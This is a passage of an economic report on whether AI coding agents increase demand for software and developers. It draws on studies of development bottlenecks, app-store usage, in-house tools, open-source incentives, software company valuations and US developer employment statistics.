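| Commits | 2.8 times | 0.60 times | 1.7 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times | 0.88 times | 1.1 times |

Buyers pay for working programs, so releases are the closest of the three measures to what the rule requires. Judged by releases, the tools of 2025 would have changed the number of developers only modestly in either direction. Forecasts of collapse or boom usually start from a measure nearer the top of the table.

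### Why unlimited code adds so little

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as review. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well extra code can make up for a shortage of human effort. At 0, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like buses and drivers. At 1 or above, enough code could make up for any shortage of people. The autocomplete figures fit a value of 0.25, which is close to fixed proportions.

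Suppose the output of one stage rises by a factor of A while people put the same effort as before into the next stage. The output of the next stage then rises by a factor of

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, and θ is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when it gets one percent more from the stage before. The best fit is σ = 0.25 and θ = 0.75. That makes ρ equal to −3, and the formula becomes

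(0.75/A³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

As A grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, so the result cannot exceed 0.25^(−1/3), or 1.59. An infinite supply of code would raise the number of files by 59 percent, and the gain would shrink further at each later stage. Applying the formula stage by stage gives the last two columns here.

| Stage | Observed with autocomplete | Model, code up 3.3 times | Model, unlimited code |
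|---|---|---|---|
| Files | +51% | +54% | +59% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +32% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +20% |
| Projects | +14% | +13% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +9% |

If the model is right, faster coding alone could raise releases only slightly more than autocomplete already had. Interactive agents raised releases by 20 percent, about twice the most that faster coding could achieve, so they must have helped with something besides writing code. Demirer and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the earlier stages, where these agents did much better than the model predicts for a tool that only writes code.

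How late in the chain AI can help therefore matters most. By the same formula, a tool that doubled the number of pull requests would raise releases by 25 percent, far more than unlimited code could. If AI took over every stage, with no human review left at the end, the ceiling would disappear.

The exact numbers deserve little weight because Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised and fitted its two parameters to five observations. The formula also holds human effort at each later stage fixed. A developer who no longer writes code can spend that time reviewing it, so the real ceiling is probably higher than 9 percent. But Chen and Stratton found the same kind of bottleneck in firms, where reviews took longer after they began using agents.

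The bottleneck in the later stages of development keeps developers necessary, but it also limits how much finished software they can produce, and so how far the price can fall. A large rise in the software people use would require AI to ease those stages too, which would also make developers easier to do without. The rising-demand scenario therefore depends on AI doing enough of the later work to make programs much cheaper, but not enough to finish them without developers.

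### More apps, but no more use

Released software may go unused. To find out whether people use it, Demirer and colleagues collected monthly data from four marketplaces: Apple's app store, Google's app store, the Chrome Web Store (which offers browser extensions), and SourceForge (an older site for desktop programs).

| Marketplace | New apps a month, earlier | New apps a month, 2026 | Share of new apps with hardly any users, during 2025 |
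|---|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | about 100,000 | rose from 79% to 86% |
| Google Play | 42,000 (January 2025, after years of decline) | about 60,000 | rose slightly |
| Chrome Web Store | 5,000 (2023) | about 13,000 | rose from 18% to 31% |
| SourceForge | | no acceleration | no data |

For each month's new apps, the study added up their total use in their first three months, measured by ratings at Apple and downloads at Google and Chrome. (The study's summary reports flat use in four marketplaces, but its usage data cover only these three.) Total use of new apps at Apple and Google was about the same in 2025 as in 2024, even though the number of new apps at Apple rose sharply during 2025. At Chrome, total use fell quickly, as it had before agents arrived.

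The new apps may be poor. Agents have made it easy to publish an app, but somebody still has to test it, polish it and adapt it to what users want. People who would once have given up halfway can now publish an app and then abandon it. In that case, the bottleneck remains but now comes after publication.

But the apps may be as good as ever and hard to find. Search results and recommendations can show only so many, and people don't gain free time when more apps exist. Demirer and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart, and they add that users may need longer than a year to discover what agents have made possible. The difference matters for the two scenarios because better AI could improve poor apps but can do little about a shortage of attention, which would mean that demand for consumer apps is near saturation. Tracking the people who install the new apps could help settle the question.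 If the apps are good but hard to find, these people should keep them about as long as they kept older ones.

Demirer and colleagues also argue that the extra apps have not given people ones that suit them better, since a growing share have no audience. Their own figures don't quite support this. If the number of new iPhone apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21 to 14 percent, the number with at least ten ratings still rose by a third. Some people may have found an app that suits them better, even though total use didn't grow.

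The app stores are also a weak test of the rising-demand scenario because a great many apps were already free. The scenario is about what buyers do when prices fall, and cheaper production can't lower a price of zero. Flat use of free apps is therefore little evidence of what a manufacturer that has never been able to afford a program for its shop floor would do if the price fell.

### Software made inside firms

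That manufacturer's program would never appear in an app store, and probably not in a public GitHub project. Demirer and colleagues say the most important gap in their data is software for businesses and software that firms make for themselves. This gap is unfortunate because the optimists' best examples of unmet need are in these categories.

*Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, by Melas-Kyriazi, reports a study by Cursor, which sells a code editor with built-in AI, and Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago. They followed developers at 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026. During that time, the average number of messages each user sent to the AI rose by 44 percent. Messages about simple tasks rose by 22 percent and messages about complex ones by 68 percent, most of it in the last six weeks. Developers first used the better models for more of the same work, then moved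 on to harder tasks four to six weeks later.

| Subject of the message | Growth |
|---|---|
| Documentation | +62% |
| Architecture | +52% |
| Code review | +51% |
| Learning | +50% |
| Appearance and styling | +15% |

Melas-Kyriazi calls the overall rise consistent with a Jevons-like effect. That may be right for AI use, since better models led people to use more of it. But messages are an input to software, as coal was to the work of steam engines, and a developer may send more of them because the program has become harder to understand. Melas-Kyriazi also suggests that more generated code creates more need for documentation and review. That fits the bottleneck model better than it fits a boom in finished programs.

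The growth in messages about architecture is just as hard to interpret, because the count would rise whether developers were doing more architecture with AI's help, as expected in the rising-demand scenario, or handing it over to AI. Cursor also has an obvious interest in reporting that better models make customers use its product more.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) studies Microsoft's rollout of two agents early that year and compares how many pull requests the same engineer merged in weeks of heavier and lighter use. This removes differences between engineers, but a busy week could by itself raise both agent use and merged pull requests. The interviews give a better idea of what the agents' use produces. One engineer described splitting a huge test project into five files, a change that "I never would have taken on in the past". This work was new and possibly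 valuable, but it produced no new program, and no user outside the team would notice it.

Surveys give more direct evidence about the software itself. Malo and colleagues report a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, in which 32 percent of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one piece of software or software feature because its own staff could build the equivalent with coding agents. The 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asked 13,338 people who build software for their own organisations what they make. The most common answers were small scripts (77.3 percent) and internal tools for a team (63 percent). Only 18.6 percent said they were replacing a product they had paid for.

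These answers suggest that firms are making much software that nobody would have sold them, which would raise the quantity of software even as some sellers lose business. But the surveys don't show how much spending moved, whether the tools work well, or whether anyone still uses them after six months, and they count a script that runs once the same as a payroll system. National statistics don't settle these questions either, because they value in-house software by what firms pay their developers. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) also notes that makers of AI models now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output.

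Large firms could check from their own records whether cheaper code leads to more software in use. They usually know which internal programs exist and which employees log in to them. For each quarter since 2024, they could count the programs that at least five people still use six months after launch. This would be much better evidence than the number of pull requests.

### Demand for AI is not demand for software

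Economists have also looked for a Jevons effect in the sale of AI itself. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where several companies can offer the same AI model at different prices. They compared daily changes in those prices with the number of tokens customers bought, and found a price elasticity just above 1. They conclude that there is little scope for a Jevons effect in the short run.

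That conclusion is compatible with an elasticity above 1 because the estimate applies to one seller of one model. Spending on that seller rises when it cuts its price, but some of the new business comes from rivals that offer the same model, so demand in the whole market responds less. The estimate also doesn't fully separate the effect of prices on demand from the effect of demand on prices. On the other hand, it may be too low because daily data leave out slow responses. A company that needs six months to add AI to its product will hardly react within days of a price cut.

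Even a perfect estimate would measure demand for tokens, which people also buy for translation, marketing and role-play. Demand for an input can also respond to price quite differently from demand for the product. In the first case of the worked example, AI costs 5 out of a program's price of 25, so if AI becomes 10 percent cheaper, the program becomes only 2 percent cheaper. With an elasticity of 1.5 for programs, buyers want about 3 percent more of them, and if each program takes as much AI as before, the use of AI also rises by 3 percent. The elasticity of demand for AI is then only 0.3, although demand for software is elastic.

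Token sales can also overstate the growth in software. When AI gets cheaper, a developer may run five agents on a problem instead of one, or have them check their work ten times, which sharply raises token sales without producing any more programs. Demand for software could therefore be either elastic or inelastic when the elasticity of demand for AI is just above 1, so that figure can't be used in the formula for developers' jobs.

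### The elasticities that job forecasts lack

None of these studies estimates the price elasticity of demand for software, the most important number for the calculation. Imas sees the same weakness in forecasts for many other occupations. The best-known figures come from a 2023 study by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, who estimated that about 80 percent of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected by AI, and roughly 19 percent could have at least half affected. Economists call this exposure. It describes only what AI could help with, but people often read it as the share of jobs that will disappear.

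Exposure figures don't measure how much more customers would buy at a lower price. In Imas's view, whether an exposed occupation grows or shrinks depends on this and on how many different tasks the job contains. Of two occupations with the same exposure, one could therefore grow while the other shrinks, and refining the exposure figures would not reveal which. According to the magazine The Argument, Imas has called for a "Manhattan Project" to gather more real-time economic data.

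The figure would be harder to collect for software than for groceries, where a shop records the price and quantity of every carton of milk. Custom programs have no standard unit, and most of their prices are private quotes. Economists could ask software firms for past quotes and which ones customers accepted, then see how many more projects went ahead as prices fell. They would also have to ask about projects that customers never requested because they assumed the price would be too high, since much of the demand in Rutt's argument comes from such projects. Quotes would still miss the programs that firms now build for themselves.

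### How cheaper production could reduce shared software

*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* describes a way in which cheaper production could lead to less open-source software, although most people who discuss the subject assume there will be at least as much software as before. Open-source software is code that anyone may use and change, usually without paying, and most new programs contain a lot of it.

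In the model, a developer first puts work into a program without knowing how good it will be. The developer then decides whether to share it, which takes further work on documentation and upkeep. The reward for sharing comes from people who use the program directly. They read its website, report faults and tell others about it, and some pay for support or offer the developer a job. When an AI agent chooses and installs the program, the agent's user may never learn the program's name.

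AI makes programs cheaper to write and easier to use, which encourages developers to produce more of them, but it also reduces the reward for sharing them. Suppose upkeep costs a developer $1,000 a year, and each direct user is worth an average of $1 a year. With 2,000 direct users, the developer earns $2,000, which more than covers the upkeep. If 70 percent of them switch to using the program through agents, the developer earns only $600 and has no reason to continue, even though just as many people use the program.

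The benefit to users in the model is

average quality × u × m^(1/s),

where m is the number of shared programs, u is how much people can get out of each one, and s, which is above 1, is higher when programs are easier to swap for one another. AI raises u. But if s is 3 and the number of programs falls to an eighth, m^(1/s) halves, which cancels out a doubling of u. With any larger fall, or any drop in quality, users end up worse off than they were without AI. The paper concludes that this is what happens in the long run if developers depend on direct users for their reward. The decline can also speed up, because every program that disappears makes the next one more expensive to write.

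If instead only professional developers use AI and everyone else keeps using programs directly, writing software becomes cheaper, the reward for sharing it stays the same, and people produce more and better open-source programs. So the restaurant owners and teachers who Schmidt forecasts will make their own software are also the people whose agents would do most to reduce the reward for sharing open-source code.

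Some evidence fits the pessimistic version. Tailwind, a free toolkit for designing web pages, has more downloads than ever, but its creator reported that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40 percent since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80 percent. Malo and colleagues found that new questions on Stack Overflow, where programmers used to discuss such tools in public, fell from an average of about 113,000 a month in 2022 to 986 in September 2026. Not all of this decline was due to AI, since the number had already dropped by more than a third between 2017 and 2022.

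The supply of shared code, by contrast, has so far grown faster. After coding agents arrived in February 2025, the number of new packages (pieces of reusable code) grew by 23 percent a year on the main registry for the Python language, compared with 1 percent a year in the two years before. On the registry for Rust, growth rose from 19 to 123 percent. These figures count only the packages created, some of which may be no more useful than the apps that nobody installs. Among open-source projects that present themselves as alternatives to commercial products, Malo and colleagues found a median of 4 contributors for those newer than ChatGPT and 167 for older ones. Older projects have had longer to attract contributors, but a project with only four can easily lose them all.

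The model may also underestimate the rewards. Large companies accounted for more than two thirds of the market for open-source services in 2022, and they usually buy support through formal contracts, which an agent's choice of package is less likely to disturb. Agents could also do much of the maintenance, which would reduce the work of sharing code. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* accepts that higher productivity lets developers manage on a slightly smaller reward, but finds that the reward per user must stay very close to today's level to prevent a large decline. Otherwise, agents will have to write a great deal of code that new programs now reuse for free, and people will have to check it.

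## Asking whether AI will do the job without a separate program

People will want less software only if something else does its job, such as an AI system that writes a report directly from a clinic's records.

### Welsh's argument and Yellin's objections

In *The End of Programming*, published in Communications of the ACM in January 2023, the computer scientist Matt Welsh predicts that AI systems that people train, rather than program, will replace most software outside very specialised uses. Welsh expects some jobs to still need only a simple program instead of a huge model, but AI would write those programs too. Engineers would spend their time choosing good examples for the model to learn from. Welsh points out that most programmers today have almost no idea how a processor works, and expects future computer scientists to know as little about writing a sorting routine.

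The prediction that AI would write the code has largely come true. This counts somewhat against the prediction that models would replace programs, because so far people have used powerful models to write many more of them. Even the non-programmer in O'Reilly's *The End of Programming as We Know It*, who describes an idea in plain English, gets back a prototype written in Python. But public records of code don't include the jobs that people give directly to an AI, so nobody knows how many more programs would otherwise have been written.

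A month after Welsh's essay, Yellin's *The Premature Obituary of Programming*, published in Communications of the ACM, responded to headlines saying that computers would soon do the coding instead of people. Yellin accepts that trained models will solve many problems now solved with written programs, and disputes only that AI will take over writing programs. Yellin argues that complex programs are hard to specify in ordinary language, that people discover some requirements only by trial and error, and that one misplaced character can break a program. Much of this no longer holds up. Yellin thought that fields where mistakes have very serious consequences, such as healthcare, would not let AI write their programs, but the healthcare operator with no software training has since built a scheduling and payroll platform with agents.

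Yellin's point about exactness has lasted better, and it is a good objection to the prediction Yellin accepted. Payroll has to be right to the cent every month. A program that calculates it correctly will give the same answer again from the same figures, while a model may not. Welsh concedes that large models are unpredictable and that people can find their limits only by experiment.

A weaker objection is that running a huge model to add up a column of numbers is expensive. Programmers have long accepted waste for convenience. Looking up a stored value, for instance, takes far more computation in Python than in older languages, but people use Python anyway because computing is cheap.

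### Three changes that people confuse

People who say AI is replacing software may mean that an AI does the task directly, that it writes a program for one use and then discards it, or that a firm builds its own program instead of buying one. These three changes have quite different effects.

| Change | Programs made | Money spent | Developers employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does the task directly | Fewer | Moves from software to AI use | Fewer |
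| AI writes a program and discards it | Many more, but few that last | Mostly goes to AI use | Few, as nobody maintains the programs |
| A firm builds its own program | More, as each firm has its own | Moves from sellers to AI use, hosting and staff | Fewer at sellers, possibly more at customers |

AI reduces the number of programs only when it does a job directly, without a separate program. Paraphrasing may be an example. Malo and colleagues searched for open-source alternatives to twelve commercial products. They found no new ones for QuillBot, which rewrites sentences, but six for the screen recorder Screen Studio, all created after coding agents arrived. A chat assistant can rewrite a sentence by itself, so few people have a reason to build another QuillBot, but recording a screen still takes a program. Malo and colleagues suggest this explanation for QuillBot but did not measure it,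 and the numbers are small.

Throwaway programs are harder to count. *Software as Content* (2026) distinguishes software that is the goal of a conversation with an AI from software that is a medium for continuing it. For example, an AI might build the clinic's owner a small screen with sliders for comparing opening hours that disappears once the owner has decided. An AI asked for a report may also write and run a short script without mentioning it, so the user would believe that no program was involved. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* adds the many versions of code that agents generate and discard while they work. Counting all of these would greatly increase the amount of software, even if people kept fewer programs than before.

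A company can also keep a system but discard its code. *Disposable Implementations* (Treude, 2026) describes agents that regenerate a program from its requirements, tests and records whenever it has to change, instead of editing the old version. The danger is losing knowledge that exists only in the old code. For example, developers might have added a safeguard for failed payments after an incident but never documented or tested it. The new version could pass every test without the safeguard, and the company would find out only when payments failed again.

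Writing everything down is also work. Treude reports an experiment by Bartz-Beielstein in which Claude Opus 5.5 rebuilt a deleted 239-line part of a forecasting library three times. Every version passed all 37 checks, but the records and checks ran to 805 lines, 3.4 times the length of the code. The experiment covered only one small module, but if larger systems need records on that scale, disposable code will still leave people with the work of maintaining them.

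### Building a program instead of buying it

A firm that builds its own program no longer pays a seller for one, but it may increase the demand for developers. Suppose a seller employs 20 developers and serves 1,000 firms. If 100 of the firms leave to build their own programs, the seller might dismiss two developers. If each of the 100 needs a tenth of a developer's time, together they employ the equivalent of ten developers, and the total rises from 20 to 28. The total falls only if each firm needs less than a fiftieth of a developer's time, or about a week a year. Agents could plausibly reduce the work to that level, and a firm might also give the work to someone who isn't a developer.

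Malo and colleagues compare the costs of the two choices over a period of months. Leaving aside factors that are hard to price, such as trust, building is cheaper when

writing + checking + moving data + monthly upkeep × months + expected cost of failures < monthly price × months + integration + administration + cost of being locked in.

AI clearly reduces the first item, but may reduce the others much less. An illustrative subscription of $200 a month comes to $7,200 over three years. A firm that can have the program written for $500 still has to spend, say, $1,500 on checking it, $1,000 on moving its data and $150 a month on hosting and maintenance. That totals $8,400 over the same period, before any failures, so buying is still cheaper unless the seller's product would cost over $1,200 to integrate and administer. Even if the code were free, the total would be $7,900.

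Some firms have decided against buying certain products, most often in technology and healthcare, according to McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*. But American investment figures show no general move away from buying. Malo and colleagues found that packaged software rose from 46.3 percent of software investment in 2022 to 49.6 percent in 2025, while software that firms built themselves fell from 14.0 to 13.3 percent. The in-house figure depends on developers' pay, so it would not capture a large increase in what a firm's existing staff built using agents. A firm can also skip one purchase and still spend more on software overall.

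Malo and colleagues propose repeating the Stack Overflow survey in 2028 to see whether more than 18.6 percent of people who build in-house software are replacing a paid product. They treat the near-total disappearance of paid applications by 2036 as an extreme hypothesis, not a forecast.

### A monthly report made in two ways

A simple calculation shows when a program is worth having. Suppose the clinic's owner wants a monthly report on missed appointments. The figures here are illustrative.

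The owner could give the records to an AI model every month. The AI costs $2 and an employee spends $10 worth of time checking the result, so each report costs $12. Alternatively, AI could write a program to produce the report. Writing it costs $30 once, plus $120 of staff time to describe the report and test the program. Each month after that, a quick check of the report costs $2, and occasional repairs, such as when the format of the records changes, average another $2.

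If F is the cost of making the program, d the cost of a report made directly by the model and r the cost of a report from the program, the two methods cost the same after

n = F / (d − r) = 150 / (12 − 4) = 18.75 reports.

| Reports so far | Model each time | Program written once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12 | $154 |
| 12 | $144 | $198 |
| 18 | $216 | $222 |
| 19 | $228 | $226 |
| 36 | $432 | $294 |

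The program is therefore cheaper from the 19th report, just over a year and a half after the start. A group of twenty clinics that each wanted the report would reach that point in the first month. If the owner needs the report only once a year, the program would take about 19 years to pay for itself, so asking the model is the obvious choice.

Cheaper AI changes this little, because both methods use it. If AI's price fell to a tenth, the program would cost $123 to make and each direct report $10.20, and the program would become cheaper from the 20th report instead of the 19th. Greater reliability would matter far more. If the owner trusted AI enough to stop checking either kind of report, a direct report would cost $2 even at AI's original price. The program's monthly repairs cost the same, so the program would never pay for itself. The direct route will spread mainly as people stop feeling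 they have to check the results.

*Agentic Compilation* (2026) derives the same general pattern for tasks on websites. The cost of using a model for every run grows in proportion to the number of runs, while the AI cost of writing a program once is fixed. In *Compiled AI*, Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on 400 short tasks in which software had to choose the right function for a request and fill in its details. Writing the program took 9,600 tokens and asking the model directly took 552 per run, so the program used fewer tokens in total after about 17 runs. After 1,000 runs, asking the model directly had used 57 times as many tokens as the program. These figures leave out people's time, which made up most of the cost in the clinic example.

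In a July survey of at least 500 senior American decision-makers by the consulting firm EY (2026), most said they were reconsidering their approach to AI because of token costs, and many were developing custom software in-house. A firm that runs the same job thousands of times a day has a good reason to pay once for a program instead of paying for tokens on every run.

### Repeatability, speed and audit

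A program can also be worth having when it costs more. Trooskens and colleagues found that their programs gave the same output from the same input every time, while the model did so 95 percent of the time. If each of the clinic's monthly reports had a 5 percent chance of coming out differently on a second attempt, there would be a 46 percent chance of this happening to at least one report in a year. A report that comes out differently isn't necessarily wrong, but two managers who each ran it might get different totals and argue over them.

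Speed matters when a receptionist is looking for a free appointment while a patient waits on the telephone, though not for a monthly report. The programs typically took 4.5 milliseconds and the model about two seconds. A task that needs fifty such steps in a row would take under a quarter of a second with the program and more than a minute and a half with the model.

Programs are also easier to audit. *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) describes a system in which AI writes rules for assessing company founders and ordinary code then applies them. If a rule gives a strange result, a person can read it, change it and run it again. A model can generate a reason for its answer, but nobody can inspect its calculation in the same way. Testing a program also exposes some mistakes early. In the experiment by Trooskens and colleagues, 4 percent of the programs gave wrong results,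 and the checks caught all of them before use.

But programs do badly when the input is messy. Trooskens and colleagues also tested 5,680 invoices with many different layouts and poor scans. Fixed text-matching rules extracted 20.3 percent of the key information correctly, while a model extracted 80.0 percent. Welsh was right about this kind of work, for which people had never been able to write good rules.

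The best result came from a program that controlled the steps and called the model only to read the invoices. It matched the 80.0 percent that the model scored alone on key information, did better on individual purchases (80.4 percent against 74.5), and typically took less than half as long. Trooskens and colleagues give a similar example from health insurance, in which a model finds the diagnosis and body mass index in a patient's chart, and a fixed rule then decides whether the insurer will pay for a drug. In systems like these, the model replaces the part of the program that was hardest to write, but people still have to make and maintain the rest. For open-ended tasks, where nobody can lay out the steps in advance, Trooskens and colleagues recommend using an agent directly.

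### Software companies' shares and prices

Investors spent much of 2026 betting that customers would need less business software. Software companies lost about $2 trillion in value over the year to August, according to *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't* (Henriques, 2026). (SaaS, or software as a service, is software that customers rent over the internet.) Salesforce, which sells software for keeping track of customers, had lost about 20 percent since January and was 40 percent below its peak. By the end of August, its shares and those of ServiceNow, another large seller, had risen sharply after both companies reported strong quarters, according to *AI Isn't Eating SaaS* (Sirois, 2026). Salesforce's shares fell again in December, which *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (Wheatley, 2026) attributes to a weak forecast.

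Meanwhile, the company's business kept growing. Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026) gives the revenue and profit for the three months to October 31. 东方财富网's *赛富时：2027财年第三财季营收116亿美元同比增13% 上调全年营收指引中值* (2026) cites the company's regulatory filing for the contracts figure.

| Salesforce, quarter to October 31, 2026 | Amount | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
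| Revenue | $11.6 billion | +13% |
| Revenue without Informatica | $11.1 billion | about +8% |
| Net income | $2.03 billion | −2.5% |
| Contracted revenue due in the next year | $33.6 billion | +14% |

Salesforce acquired Informatica, a data company, so the growth of about 8 percent is a better measure of demand for what Salesforce already sold. Salesforce expects total growth of 8 to 10 percent next quarter. The company is growing, but these results don't suggest that cheap AI has caused a boom in demand for its products.

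Investors are partly concerned about how companies charge for software. Business software has usually cost a fixed amount per user, or "seat". Suppose a firm has 100 people answering customers' questions and pays $100 a month for each person's seat, or $10,000 in total. If AI agents take over the work of 60 of them, the firm needs only 40 seats and pays $4,000, even though people and agents together may use the software more than before. If the agents resolve 12,000 questions a month, the seller would have to charge 50 cents for each to recover the lost $6,000.

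Sellers have started to move beyond per-seat pricing. Frontier's *Salesforce and monday.com Shift AI Agent Pricing Beyond Seats* (2026) reports that Salesforce now sells its agents by credits, conversations, users and resolved requests, while monday.com, which sells project management software, combines seats with AI credits. The new pricing may bring in more or less revenue than the old. A customer could compare the price of a resolved request with what another company's agent would charge, which is harder to do with the price of a seat.

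Software companies' share prices can fall while use of their software grows, because the prices depend on the profits that investors expect over many years. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year, investors expect this to grow by 5 percent a year indefinitely, and they want a return of 10 percent. A standard formula values the company at 100 / (0.10 − 0.05) = $2,000 million. If they come to expect growth of only 3 percent, the value falls to 100 / (0.10 − 0.03) = $1,429 million. The company has lost 29 percent of its value although its profits, and perhaps its customers' use of its software, are still rising. Henriques writes that pessimists have moved from predicting that these companies will fail to predicting weaker prices and thinner profits, which would be bad for shareholders but might increase use.

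Revenue is a better guide, but it can rise because a company raises its prices or buys another company, and long contracts can delay a fall for years. Measures of use are more direct but have their own faults. EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026) reports that Salesforce's AI agents and features handled 7.2 billion tasks in the quarter, compared with 4 billion in an earlier period, but Salesforce chose what to count as a task and has restated the earlier figure. Salesforce is also a poor guide to companies with simpler products, since customers who have kept years of records in its system can't easily leave. Malo and colleagues expect narrow tools, such as those for merging PDF files, to lose customers sooner.

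### Whether agents need more software

Optimists reply that agents are heavy users of software. Henriques gives the example of an agent trying to close a sale. It has to look up the customer, record each conversation and store the contract, and it needs years of history to make sense of these records. On this view, AI models will become interchangeable, while companies that hold the data will gain. Henriques points to Salesforce's agent product, whose annual recurring revenue grew fifteenfold, from $100 million to $1.5 billion, in the first year and a half after its launch.

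The argument is convincing about records. Suppose an AI answers the clinic's telephone and the owner no longer wants a booking program. The appointments still have to be stored somewhere that survives a power cut, and two patients who call at once must not be given the same time. A database handles both reliably, while an AI relying on its own memory would not. The calendar screen, menus and reminder settings could disappear, but the stored data would remain, as would the decision about whether each appointment should include a clinic identifier.

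The argument is less convincing about who gains. The agent needs a database, but not necessarily Salesforce's, and the critics feared that Salesforce would become a store of data that agents occasionally consult. The high cost of moving old records helps Salesforce keep its existing customers for now, but it doesn't deter new businesses from choosing another database, because they have no records to move.

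Heavier use of software also doesn't necessarily mean that people make more of it. A million agents can use the same database product. The clinic might rent its AI receptionist from a company that uses one design for storing appointments across thousands of other clinics. The software would then be used more than ever, but a developer who would once have built the clinic a booking program would have no work to do for it.

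## Reading the figures on how many developers are employed

If a clinic rents an AI receptionist, the developer who would have built its booking program has to find other work. Employment statistics should show whether developers in general are finding it. Optimists and pessimists usually quote different series of these statistics.

### Output growth minus productivity growth

The number of developers equals output divided by productivity. For small changes, this gives

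growth in developers ≈ growth in output − growth in productivity.

If firms produce 10 percent more software in a year and each developer produces 6 percent more, firms need about 4 percent more developers. This relationship is true by definition, so it can't explain why output grew.

Bessen (2026) applies this reasoning to the United States in *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs*. Output per developer, adjusted for changes in software prices, grew by 3.9 percent a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0 percent a year from 2022 to 2025. But output grew by about 9.3 percent a year, so firms needed roughly 3 percent more developers each year even as AI made them faster. Developer employment reached a record 2.5 million in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

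These figures are not entirely consistent, since going from 2.1 to 2.5 million in a little over three years is growth of about 5.5 percent a year, not 3 percent. Bessen doesn't say which years the 9.3 percent covers. If it is an average since 2003, output must have grown faster recently, at nearly 12 percent a year. A count for a single month can also be unusually high or low, and Bessen calls the recent productivity data only suggestive.

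Mistakes in measuring software prices change output growth and productivity growth by the same amount, so they don't affect the difference between the two. If prices fell two points a year faster than the official index shows, output growth would be 11.3 percent and productivity growth 8.0 percent, but the difference would still be 3.3 points. A mistake in counting developers matters more because it changes both the employment and productivity figures.

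Bessen points out that output per developer rose by 150 percent between 2003 and 2025 while the number of developers kept growing, and finds it hard to see why a further 50 percent would reduce employment. Whether it does depends on how fast the gain arrives. At 6 percent a year it takes seven years, and if output keeps growing by 9.3 percent a year, firms will then need 24 percent more developers. If the gain arrives in two years, they will need 20 percent fewer. Lower prices would probably make output grow faster, but over those two years it would have to grow by more than 22 percent a year to prevent a fall in the number of developers.

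### Why the figures don't give an elasticity

If software prices fell by 6 percent a year, matching productivity growth, and output rose by 9.3 percent a year, dividing output growth by the price decline suggests an elasticity of 1.55. But people would have bought more software even at constant prices, because incomes rose, smartphones and cloud services created new uses, and companies have recently spent heavily on AI products. The more of the growth that came from these causes, the lower the implied elasticity.

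| Yearly growth in demand if prices had not changed | Growth left for lower prices to explain | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.3% | 1.55 |
| 3.3% | 6.0% | 1.0 |
| 5% | 4.3% | 0.7 |

Nobody knows which row is right, so Bessen's data are compatible with both elastic and inelastic demand.

The speed-up after 2022 is a slightly better test. Productivity growth rose by 2.1 points, so under the basic rule, growth in developers should have changed by 2.1 × (e − 1) points if nothing else had changed. That would be a rise of about one point with an elasticity (e) of 1.5, or a fall of about one point with an elasticity of 0.5.

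*AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), by two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, reports that the number of coders is still growing, but much more slowly than before 2022. The Decoder's *US programmer job growth nearly halved since ChatGPT launched, Fed study finds* gives the size of the slowdown. Taken alone, the slowdown would suggest an elasticity below 1. Bessen's figures suggest the opposite. If the 9.3 percent is an average since 2003, the number of developers grew by about 4.8 percent a year over the whole period and by 5.5 percent a year after ChatGPT.

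The two studies count different people. Crane and Soto include every occupation that involves a lot of programming, about 3.7 percent of American workers, or roughly six million. Developers could therefore have done well while other coders did badly. The test also doesn't account for the many other things that changed in 2022.

### The latest official counts

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, updated in August 2026, has the newest official annual count. O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* gives the 2024 figure for developers, and the previous edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics page gives the combined total for developers and testers that year. The number of testers is the difference between the two.

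| Jobs in the United States | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 1,693,800 | 1,717,800 | +1.4% |
| Testers | 201,700 | 187,600 | −7.0% |
| Both | 1,895,500 | 1,905,400 | +0.5% |

The fall in the number of testers seems to count against the expectation that checking will keep people in work. Developers or agents may have taken over some of the testing, but one year is too short to tell.

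Bessen's total is almost 800,000 higher than the official one, far too much for a few months of growth to explain. The most likely reason is that different people classify the jobs. In a household survey, people describe their own work, and someone who writes software at a bank may answer "developer" when the bank lists the job as "analyst". Growth rates from the two sources are therefore safer to compare than totals, but they also differ widely.

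The Bureau has also lowered its ten-year forecast. A year ago it expected the number of developers to grow by 16 percent, and it now expects 10 percent, still well above the 3 percent it expects for all occupations. Lemire, a computer scientist, finds in *The data does not show mass unemployment* (2026) that developers made up a larger share of the American population in 2025 than in 2021.

The figures for 2026 are only partial. CBINEWS's *美国就业市场整体下滑，但科技行业逆势增岗，软件开发岗最多* (2026) reports an analysis of official data by CompTIA, a trade association. In July, employment in technology occupations fell by about 26,000, yet the unemployment rate in those occupations slipped from 2.9 to 2.8 percent. CBINEWS takes this to mean that displaced workers are quickly finding new jobs. But since technology employment fell, some of them must have moved to other occupations or stopped looking. Monthly figures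 for a group this small also vary a good deal.

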